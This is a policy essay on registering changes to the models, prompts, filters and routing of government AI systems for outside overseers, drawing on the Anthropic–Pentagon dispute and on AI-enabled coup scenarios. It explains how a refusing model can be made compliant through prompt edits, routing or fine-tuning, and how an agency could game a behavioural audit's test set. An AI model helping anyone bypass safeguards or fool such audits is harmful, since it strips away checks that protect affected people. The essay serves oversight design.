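# Registering model versions and safety-setting changes in government AI for outside overseers

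## How government AI systems are run, changed and overseen

Government agencies use AI systems that sometimes refuse a task, and the people who run such a system can usually change it until it complies. One proposal in AI governance would require agencies to record these changes in a register and notify a body that does not answer to the officials in charge. Whether that would achieve anything depends on how these systems work and who can examine them.

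In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency uses an AI system, built on a large language model, to draft letters to claimants. On Monday a manager tells it to write notices ending payments to 4,000 people on disability benefit. The system declines because the agency's own rules require a human to review each file first, and the files show no reviews. On Tuesday an administrator adds two sentences to the system's standing instructions, saying that reviews now take place elsewhere and that the system should stop checking for them. On Wednesday the manager's request goes through and the letters go out. Nobody has resigned, the agency has bought nothing new, and the claimants have no way of learning that the system first declined.

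In 2025, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude, Anthropic's language model, refused some of their prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the CDC was using the general commercial version, and Anthropic worked with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The court found no sign of malice or negligence, and a public health agency has obvious reasons to ask things that a consumer product refuses. The episode appears in the court's public order because government lawyers raised it repeatedly in a separate dispute, Anthropic's lawsuit over the President's order that every federal agency stop using its products and the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk.

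### What a configuration consists of

A system's configuration is everything that determines how it behaves in use: the model's weights, the system prompt, the filters, the tools, the data sources and the routing between models.

A language model computes each reply from its weights, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, set during training. A developer first trains the model on a huge body of text and then on examples of better and worse answers. Most of a model's tendency to decline certain requests comes from this later stage. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights only a little, but that can be enough to change how the model behaves. Fine-tuning can make a model better at reading benefit forms, and it can also make the model less likely to refuse requests, sometimes without anyone intending it.

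The system prompt is text that the model receives before every user's request. It sets out what the system is for, which rules apply and which cases should go to a human. Someone can change it in a few minutes with a text editor, without altering the model's weights. Tuesday's edit was a change to the system prompt. Such edits have limits, because training can make a model decline a request whatever the prompt contains.

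Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that scan requests or replies and block or flag some of them. They can differ considerably between two products with nearly the same name. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has only a monitor that attaches risk scores to prompts. The monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The court also lists a usage policy among the protections, but the policy is a contract term that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing on the Pentagon's systems. It is therefore not part of the configuration, and rewriting it changes what the customer has promised without affecting the model's output.

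Tools are programs that the model can call on, such as a database search or a mail system. Data sources are the documents it can consult. Both can affect whether the model refuses a request. If the invented system had learned of the review rule from a staff manual, an administrator could have ended the refusal by removing the manual from its library, without changing the prompt.

A router decides which model gets each request. It may send simple questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. If one model tends to decline certain requests, the router may send them to another model that accepts them. The first model stays installed and unchanged, and would still decline those requests, but they no longer reach it.

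The safety settings are the parts of a configuration that make a system refuse, warn, log or hand a request to a human. A substitution is any change that replaces a system that refused a task, or would refuse it, with one that will do it. Tuesday's two sentences were a substitution by this definition, even though the model was still the same on Wednesday.

### Who can change it

A typical government AI system involves four parties. The developer trains the model, and a cloud operator runs the computers that host it. A contractor, often called an integrator, builds the application that officials use. The agency buys the finished system and uses it. One company may fill two of these roles, and an agency with good engineers may do its own integration.

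What each party can change depends on where the model runs. Under hosted access, the agency sends requests to servers that the developer or the cloud operator controls. On a closed network, a copy of the model runs on machines cut off from the internet, and updates arrive only when the people in charge of the network allow them. The table shows the usual pattern, though contracts vary.

| Part | Hosted access | Closed network |
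|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer; a customer only through a fine-tuning service, if there is one | Whoever may install a new model; the contractor or agency by fine-tuning, if it holds the weights and has the right |
| System prompt | The contractor or agency; some developers add text of their own | The contractor or agency |
| Filters | The developer or cloud operator; the contractor can add more | The contractor, cloud operator or agency |
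| Tools and data sources | The contractor or agency | The contractor or agency |
| Routing | Any of the four, each within its own layer | The cloud operator, contractor or agency |

Developers can change a system most freely when the agency uses it through hosted access. The developer can adjust a filter or retire an old version on its own systems, and the agency may notice only that the answers have changed. Many providers let a customer stay on a named version for a time, which keeps the weights fixed but not necessarily the filters.

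A developer has almost no role on a closed network after it delivers the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic's role on the Pentagon's systems ends once it provides the model. The company cannot see the prompts, alter the installed copy or shut it down. It also cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, and the cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before they approve it for operations.

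In September 2026 a second court, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached a different conclusion from much the same facts. Ruling under another statute, it upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The judges found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The two rulings are compatible on the technical facts, which are that an installed copy stays as delivered and the next version comes from the same developer.

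The contractor and the agency control the prompt, tools and routing around a deployed model, even on a closed network. The district court's word for such a model, "static", describes only its weights. Swapping the model is technically simple, according to a source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosts Claude on secure military networks, who spoke to Scientific American for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The surrounding work is slow, because staff have to detach each integration piece by piece and the new model has to pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Those reviews presumably leave paperwork behind, but it is much less clear whether adding two sentences to a system prompt would trigger any of them.

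Contractors can also replace one model with another. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, one of Anthropic's partners switched from Claude to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Operators of shared platforms can remove models even faster. When the President ordered agencies to drop Anthropic in February 2026, the General Services Administration suspended every Anthropic model on USAi, the platform through which it offers AI to other agencies. An agency that uses the models can block access itself, as the Office of Personnel Management did the same day.

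An agency can do all this while knowing little about what it runs. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on agencies' use of AI, tells agencies without access to a model to test it from outside, for instance by querying it and observing the outputs. A second OMB memo, issued in December 2025, covers the purchase of language models. It advises agencies to avoid demanding the weights where practicable, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies may ask for the system prompts and for the types of output that filters restrict, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). Vendors who did not build the model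 are to disclose the controls they have added to it, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. But Government Executive (2025) quotes the memo as saying that vendors further from the developer will generally have less information to share. An agency that buys through two intermediaries may therefore be unable to give an overseer a full description of its own configuration.

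### Who oversees the agency

An outside overseer is a body that does not answer to the officials who run the system. The United States has several, most of which are much better at questioning officials than at stopping what they do.

Inspectors general are the overseers closest to an agency's work, but they are only partly outsiders. Each works inside an agency with a staff of auditors and investigators. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives them access to the agency's records and the power to subpoena documents from outside parties, including contractors. They report to the agency's head and to Congress, but cannot order the agency to undo a decision. The President can remove those who are presidential appointees, and removed more than a dozen at once in January 2025. At a few departments, including Defense, the secretary can halt an inquiry on national security grounds, though Congress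 must then be told.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the audit office of Congress. Its head serves a single fifteen-year term. It has a legal right to agency records, which it can enforce in court, though its rights are weaker for intelligence. Its recommendations are not binding. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the federal government's AI requirements, reports that officials at OMB and the White House science office declined to meet the auditors, although the science office sent written comments. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of the 35 AI recommendations that GAO made to 19 agencies in December 2023. The review also lists ten oversight and advisory groups with a role in federal AI, all in the executive branch.

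Congressional committees have stronger powers. They can call witnesses, issue subpoenas and write conditions into an agency's budget or into law. But a subpoena generally needs the support of the chair or a majority, so a committee controlled by the President's party may be reluctant to issue one. A determined agency can also prolong a dispute over documents until interest in the question fades.

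Intelligence agencies have fewer overseers. OMB's rules mostly do not apply to them, since Vought excludes AI that forms part of a national security system and exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from the yearly public inventory of AI uses. The House and Senate intelligence committees do much of the oversight instead. Their members and staff can see classified material, and the law requires the executive branch to keep them informed of intelligence activities. However, they depend heavily on what the agencies choose to explain, and they can seldom tell the public what they have heard.

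Of the bodies described here, only the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court routinely approves or rejects in advance what the government proposes to do. Its eleven judges, whom the Chief Justice picks from the federal district courts, rule on applications to conduct surveillance and on some of the procedures for handling what the government collects. They work in secret and usually hear only the government's side, though they can appoint an outside lawyer to argue against it. Their authority covers surveillance, so a change to an AI system would come before them only if it was relevant to something they had approved or were about to approve, and only if the government raised it or they asked.

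In parliamentary systems such as Britain's, ministers sit in the legislature and answer to it directly, but the majority that keeps them in office usually also controls its committees. Audit offices, courts and specialised commissioners, such as those who review surveillance warrants, therefore do more of the independent checking.

At the benefits agency, the inspector general or GAO could demand both Monday's and Tuesday's system prompts, provided that someone had kept Monday's, and a committee could summon the administrator. All of them would first need a reason to think that something had changed. A record of the change, sent to them routinely, would supply that reason, but the letters might already be in the post by then. A clerk who refused on Monday would have delayed the letters at least until the manager found another clerk. The question about any such register is therefore which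 effects of a clerk's refusal, if any, it can reproduce.

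## What refusal does in an agency, and what replacement removes

A clerk's refusal to send the 4,000 notices may stop them, delay them, force the manager to find a substitute, alert other people, leave a witness, or, if expected, deter the manager from giving the order at all. Replacing the clerk can remove some of these effects and leave others, so it helps to distinguish them.

A refusal stops the act only if nobody else has the skill, password or legal authority to do it, or if everybody who has them also refuses. This is rare. Delay is much more common, and its value depends on what else is happening at the time. Losing three days matters little to a manager with a year to spare, but it matters a great deal if a judge is due to hear the claimants' case on Thursday.

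Finding a substitute takes time and puts the manager at risk. He has to ask another clerk, who may also refuse and who now knows what he wants. Word may reach a union representative or the inspector general. The clerk who refused can also testify in court two years later about what the manager ordered and what he said when she objected.

A manager who foresees all this may never give the order. This deterrence could easily be the most important of the six effects, but it has the least evidence because when it works, there is no event to study.

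The effects can also occur separately. A clerk who quietly resigns causes a delay and a search for a replacement but may alert nobody. One who sends the letters and then writes to the inspector general alerts someone without causing any delay.

### The South Korean commanders

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, whose members can end martial law by a majority vote. Commanders who refused orders during the crisis probably prevented a greater catastrophe, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 post from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI.

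Kwak Jong-keun, who led the army's special forces, later testified that President Yoon had told him by phone to break down the doors and bring out the people inside, and that he had not done so. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law.

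The commanders say they stopped the removal of the lawmakers. They only needed to delay it until morning, because the vote was hours away. After officers in two separate commands held back, their superiors looked for a substitute but had no time to find one in a third. The commanders did not deter the order, and their refusals did little to alert anyone that night, since Yoon had announced martial law on television and a crowd was already at the gates. The commanders mattered a great deal as witnesses, in parliament and then in court.

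The commanders were only part of the explanation. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the citizens who resisted as well as the soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. Much official refusal probably looks like Kwak's. He obeyed the order to send his troops to the Assembly, for which prosecutors charged him, and balked at the next one.

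### The argument that AI staff remove the check

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could end rulers' dependence on other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, and this spreads power through society. An AI workforce that could do those jobs and obeyed one person would remove that need. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing, since the ruler could replace the strikers. The ruler would also no longer need the people who had supported the coup.

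Their argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, and that governments and armies have already put to work, not today's systems. They expect pressure to make such systems follow the law, so they do not think blind obedience to leaders will be the default, but they worry that leaders would successfully resist that pressure. In one of their scenarios, a popular president demands AI systems throughout the executive branch that put presidential directives first and check legality only minimally. Officials resign and the press objects, but the president replaces the staff anyway. In another, an army buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first.

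The 2026 post from Forethought applies the argument to the near term. Its author expects that as AI replaces people in government, nobody will be left to "refuse or slow-roll" unlawful orders. The author adds that large bureaucracies slow leaders down even when nobody objects. Other institutions are poorly placed to make up for this loss, because companies often sign contracts that forbid them to keep any data from government use, and legislatures often lack access and capacity. A coup is the extreme case, but the author expects checks and balances to weaken well before that point.

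Anthropic makes the same argument in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which sets out how the company wants its models to think and behave. The company reasons that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could make those others unnecessary. It therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure requires, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

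Refusal only works while the model that refuses stays in place. A general who gives an unlawful order to a thousand soldiers cannot know which of them will refuse, and has to deal with each one who does. A thousand copies of a model with the same weights and system prompt, however, will mostly respond alike. If they refuse, their refusal is stronger than a clerk's because there may be no willing copy to turn to. But a single edit to the shared prompt can end the refusal in all of them.

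How much this matters depends partly on how good the human check was. Officials often obey, and a model trained to follow the law might refuse more dependably than a clerk who needs the salary. The Forethought post favours work on such training, and also notes that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people because they write out their reasoning and create records automatically. Both advantages depend on who controls the configuration and the records. It also matters how many people an agency still needs. At present, people have to install the model, write the prompt and act on the output, and any of them can object.

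### Refusal by a model, a developer or an operator

A model refuses when it declines a request in its output, as Claude did at the CDC. Whoever controls the relevant part of the configuration can try to remove that refusal without consulting anyone who disagrees.

A developer refuses through its contract, by ruling out certain uses and declining to sell on other terms. This can make a deal much harder to sign while doing almost nothing to stop a prohibited act. A Pentagon user who asked Claude for something Anthropic's policy prohibited would have met resistance only if the model itself declined.

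A human operator refuses by not typing the request, or by not acting on the answer. To get around this, the agency has to reassign or dismiss the operator, who will remember what happened and may have legal protection.

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the developer refused, not the model, which limits what the case can show about a model's refusals. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court in Washington also counted against the company some instances in which its model had supposedly declined government tasks, even though Anthropic had later resolved them.

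### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025. The relationship was good, according to the facts set out by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon users was looser than its commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

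In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

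Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that threatening to use the Act implied Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied it was a danger.

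Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, the President posted an order for all agencies to stop using its products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted a ban on military contractors doing any commercial activity with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

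The paperwork came after Hegseth's post. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, completed a four-page risk memo one business day later, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two statutes.

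The early rulings went in opposite directions. Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March, but her injunction neither required the Pentagon to use Claude nor prevented it from lawfully moving to another supplier. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the separate designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage military procurement during an active conflict. The Pentagon therefore continued the removal.

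Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that the work on Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system built by Palantir, had moved months earlier. The department missed its own 180-day deadline, which ran out on 1 September.

It is harder to tell how well the replacements performed. Before approving a new Claude model, evaluators had compared its answers to realistic prompts with earlier baselines and with human responses. For the rival models, Michael offered users' impressions. He said that people on Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster than both. This praise is second-hand and comes from one side of a lawsuit. Versions of frontier models tuned for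 government use had also recently arrived on GenAI.mil, where Vincent found mixed opinions. One official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed this to GenAI.mil having no way to build agents or connect the model to an inbox, so we can learn little about the models themselves from the comparison.

Michael also said that, regardless of the dispute, the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had recommended in 2025 that governments buy critical AI from several independent providers, though their aim was to make coups harder. But an agency with three approved models can also get around a refusal by any one of them more easily than an agency with only one model can.

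### The rulings and the end of use

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that the statute covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement over contract terms. In her view, the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, so the ruling did not protect a model's place in an agency.

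The appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statute in that case does not require the government to show hostile intent. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the court focused on whether a supplier's actions could deny or limit functions the government considers operationally necessary. The analysis also warns that the government could now use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

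Soon afterwards a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had ceased using Anthropic's products.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

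### Who could alter the deployed model

The government's account of the danger changed during the case. In his March memo, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. In a declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would do so. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from future updates.

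At a hearing that same day, 24 March, Anthropic's lawyer said that the company could not alter Claude's functions or access once it was running on government systems. Eric Hamilton, for the government, did not dispute this. S&P Global reported that he also conceded the government had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without the Pentagon's consent, though he said an audit was underway. Axios' *Anthropic* describes a filing in which the company told the appeals court that it could not make such changes and had no "kill switch".

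By the summer the government's lawyers were telling Lin that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would deliver a new version that it had secretly altered in training. Nobody can rule that out completely for any developer, since tests may miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. Lin answered that many defense suppliers could hide something in an update, and that the government had no grounds for suspecting Anthropic. The appeals court found the theoretical ability to do so sufficient.

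The concession about access matters for any register because it leaves only the government and its suppliers able to make changes. The government spent months in court on the risk that a vendor would secretly make a model less obedient, but nobody in the case had reason to ask who would notice if officials secretly made it more obedient.

### The case against vendor limits

The Pentagon did have a serious argument that does not depend on sabotage. Voters elect the President, who commands the armed forces under laws that Congress writes, but they do not elect Anthropic. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, made this argument in a post quoted by MeriTalk, saying that operational control belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company". Michael added a practical complaint, saying that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon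 telephone the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. An officer under fire can hardly wait for a company to answer the phone. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

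This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon buy from someone else, which Anthropic had offered to help it do, but a much weaker one for barring contractors from all business with the company. It also holds only if the law already sets the right limits, which was the point in dispute on surveillance. It is weaker, too, against a refusal by the Pentagon's own officers, who are inside the chain of command and have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. If AI systems take over these officers' work and vendors may not set limits, any refusal has to come from the system itself, whose configuration the department controls.

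### Why a changed prompt would have gone unnoticed

Anthropic's refusal had some of the effects of an official's. It made the Pentagon look for a substitute, although one was available within hours. It also alerted almost everyone and left a detailed court record. It is less clear whether it stopped or delayed anything, because the dispute was about permission rather than a particular order, and the Pentagon kept using Claude while it switched. The government may have deterred other vendors from objecting, rather than being deterred itself. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment.

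The Pentagon's migration took months because Claude was deeply integrated there. Civilian agencies, which mostly offered Claude as a separate tool, moved far faster. The Treasury had removed it within a week, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March. Even a complete change of vendor can therefore be quick, and the Pentagon's migration is a poor guide to how long a replacement usually takes.

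The publicity came instead from Anthropic speaking out and from the President and Hegseth answering on social media. The company then had billions of dollars in revenue at stake and a legal claim to bring. It saw the documents behind the designation only after it had sued. One of the two statutes required Hegseth to notify congressional committees and explain which milder measures he had considered. He sent six identical letters without that explanation, and the committees did not ask for more. Congress therefore learned less about the replacement from the official notice than anyone could later read in the court file.

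Suppose the Pentagon had signed a contract with the two limits in it, and Claude Gov had then declined a request to search Americans' messages in bulk. A contractor adds a paragraph to the system prompt describing the messages as foreign, and the model complies. This is as much a substitution as the move to ChatGPT was, but it takes minutes and requires no migration. Anthropic cannot see the prompt, so it does not know that anyone has broken the contract. It is still being paid and has no reason to sue. The notice requirement in the supply-chain statute does not apply, because it covers the exclusion of a supplier.

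Even then, some of what a refusing official does might still happen. The model may still decline, and the contractor would have to try a more drastic change. The person who types the new paragraph could also object, or tell someone about it later. But the administrator at the benefits agency typed two sentences about where reviews take place, and she may never have learned that the system had refused anything.

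## What counts as a change worth reporting

The administrator's two sentences were a substitution because the system then did a task it had refused. But agencies make many substitutions that no overseer needs to hear about. No two language models decline exactly the same requests, so almost any upgrade makes some request succeed that would have failed before. If agencies had to report every such change, inspectors general would soon stop reading the notices. Limiting reports to "important" changes would let the officials who made a change decide whether it was important. A reporting rule therefore needs a test for material changes, meaning those large enough to trigger a duty to record or report them.

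Whether a change counts as a substitution doesn't depend on its motive. The work to make Claude answer the CDC's prompts was a substitution, though apparently a sensible one. A contractor can also make a substitution by accident while fine-tuning a model for something else.

### The forms of substitution

Each form of substitution has a harmless counterpart that looks much the same from outside. The table uses the invented benefits agency.

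| Form | Substitution | Similar routine maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | The agency installs a rival model because it will write the notices | The developer retires a version and the agency moves to its successor |
| Retraining the model | A contractor fine-tunes it on notices that went out without a review | A contractor fine-tunes it to read a new claim form |
| Rewriting the system prompt | The administrator adds that reviews take place elsewhere | The administrator corrects the office's opening hours |
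| Loosening a filter | The contractor stops a filter from blocking mass terminations | The contractor stops a filter from blocking the names of medicines |
| Routing to another model | The router sends termination notices to a model that accepts them | The router sends short letters to a cheaper model |
| Moving the task outside the register | The manager pastes the files into a system that the register does not list | The agency closes one registered system and opens another |

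The same person can often perform maintenance and make a substitution one after the other, sometimes on the same screen. A change is maintenance if the system still declines what it declined before. If moving to a successor model ends a refusal, the move is also a substitution, whatever the agency intended.

A change of model can be hard to see because the name may stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, studied how nine AI developers and seven hosting companies disclose changes to models already in use. They found that the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months across ten documented releases. Safety settings can also change while the model stays the same. Microsoft's Azure service switches on a content filter that OpenAI's own service lacks, so an agency that moves the same OpenAI model between the two gains or loses a filter.

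Moving the task elsewhere is the hardest form to detect, since nobody changes the registered system and it would still refuse the manager today. The only trace is a refused request followed, some days later, by 4,000 letters that the system did not write. An overseer could find this by comparing the refusal record with what the agency sent out.

An administrator who expects a refusal can also make the edit before the system can refuse. If she had added her two sentences on the Sunday, the system would never have declined and the refusal record would be empty. Recognising that edit as a substitution requires working out what the old configuration would have done, which usually means keeping a copy that still runs.

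### Judging a change by the component

Under the simplest test, a change to any listed part of a configuration is material. Abraham and Bucknall propose a list that includes system prompts, filters, data sources, routing and tools, and they would require the provider to log each change within a fixed period. The administrator knows she edited the prompt on Tuesday, so she needs no measurements to know that she has to log the edit.

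If every change to a prompt had to be reported, even new opening hours would need an entry. An agency that corrects its prompts twice a week would produce about a hundred entries a year for each system, nearly all of them routine. That is manageable for an automated log, but too many for notices that a person has to read.

Narrower versions are meant to cover only the big changes. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), which compares ways to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model should take on legal duties, considers thresholds based on how much the modification cost or how much computing power it used. Both are fairly easy to measure, but a computing threshold misses modifications that use little computing power and still raise the risk, and Tuesday's two sentences required no training.

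The component test also fails when the important change happens in a different system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital with several linked AI systems. One rates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The supplier of the rating system recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The ward system now receives ratings that mean something slightly different from those its makers tested it on. As a result, it may miss patients who are getting worse, even though a log of changes to the ward system would have no entries.

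Systems that learn while in use cause a similar difficulty. AI agents carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, and their behaviour can drift as they run. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that nobody can measure whether an agent has undergone a substantial modification unless someone defines which parts of the running system count as its state. For example, an agent that stores past cases might stop asking about reviews because officials have told it 300 times that the review is done, even though no administrator has edited anything.

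### Judging a change by measured behaviour

A behavioural test sends requests to the old and new configurations and compares how often each refuses. It works whichever component changed, and it can detect unintended changes. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a proposal for adapting American administrative law to AI, would similarly presume that an agency owes the public extra procedure when an update shifts the outcomes of its decisions by more than a preset threshold. It argues that requiring the full process for every small adjustment would freeze the use of AI.

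The number of requests such a test needs depends mostly on how small a change the overseer wants to detect. Suppose the old version refuses a share $p_1$ of the test requests and the new version a share $p_2$. A standard approximation for the number of requests to put to each version is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The two $z$ values depend on how often the test may be wrong. A two-sided error rate of 5% means that when nothing has changed, the test reports a rise or a fall one time in twenty, so $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. A power of 80% means the test detects a real change of the stated size four times in five, so $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

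To detect a fall in refusals from 90% to 70%, the overseer needs about 59 requests per version (7.85 × [0.09 + 0.21] / 0.20²). To detect a fall from 90% to 85%, the overseer needs about 680 (7.85 × [0.09 + 0.1275] / 0.05²). A common variant of the formula gives similar results, 62 and 686.

Running either number of requests takes little computing time. Writing 680 realistic requests that the system ought to refuse is more work, and they have to differ from each other. Sending one request 680 times would mostly show how the system treats that request.

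The formula can also show whether a published shift was large enough to measure easily. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) discusses a model that recommended urgent care in 29.0% of test cases before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards. About 72 cases per version would be enough to detect a fall of that size. The formula can't show whether the fall is large enough to matter legally, and the paper notes that the EU's definition contains no numerical threshold.

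An average can hide the kind of edit that the administrator made. Suppose the test set holds 680 requests, ten for each of 68 kinds of task, and the old version refuses 90% of them. Her edit affects only termination notices without a review, and the new version writes those ten letters instead of refusing. The overall refusal rate falls from 90% to about 88.5%. The overseer would need roughly 6,700 requests per version to detect that drop reliably. With 680, the overseer would detect it about one time in seven.

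The overseer could look at each kind of task separately, which would make a fall from ten refusals to none obvious. But running 68 tests at a 5% error rate allows three or four false alarms on average after every edit, so someone would have to set a stricter standard for each test. When the system has already refused a request, a simpler check is to give the new version the same request several times, since its answers can vary. If Wednesday's system writes the letters that Monday's refused to write, the change is clear without a statistical test.

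Small changes can also go undetected if the overseer compares each version only with the one before it. Ten edits that each lower the refusal rate by two percentage points would take it from 90% to 70%. The overseer would need about 3,800 requests per version to detect the first edit, but only 59 per version to detect the difference between the original and the last version. The overseer should therefore compare each version with a fixed baseline, and the agency should not be able to reset that baseline by calling each new version the standard.

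The overseer has to keep the test set from the agency, because an administrator who has it could keep the score high even if the model stopped refusing other harmful requests. She could fine-tune the model to refuse those 680 requests, or have the router send them to the old model and everyone else's requests to the new one. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to optimise for any fixed test set, and suggest rotating the questions or giving qualified outsiders tests that are not public. Any request run on the agency's system ends up in the agency's logs, so the overseer needs fresh requests for later rounds, or a copy of both versions to test elsewhere.

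Even a well-run behavioural test will flag some harmless changes. If the CDC's version of Claude declined legitimate questions about disease 90% of the time, and a configuration change cut that to 70%, the drop in refusals would look the same as a loss of safeguards. Someone has to read the requests and decide which ones the system should have refused.

### Judging a change by purpose

Under a purpose test, a change is material when the system starts to serve a different use. This test can catch changes that the other tests miss. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its staff a general AI assistant and then finds that the personnel department is using it to compare job candidates. Nobody has edited the assistant, and it answers as before, but it may now be influencing who gets a job. Schnurr is unsure whether this use brings the assistant under Europe's strictest rules.

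The hypothetical agency's system writes letters to claimants both before and after Tuesday's edit, so the agency would not have to report the edit under a test based on purpose. Much depends on how broadly the agency first describes that purpose. "Drafting correspondence" covers both an appointment reminder and a notice ending someone's income. If the description were "drafting letters about decisions that a named official has reviewed", Wednesday's batch would at least count as a new use.

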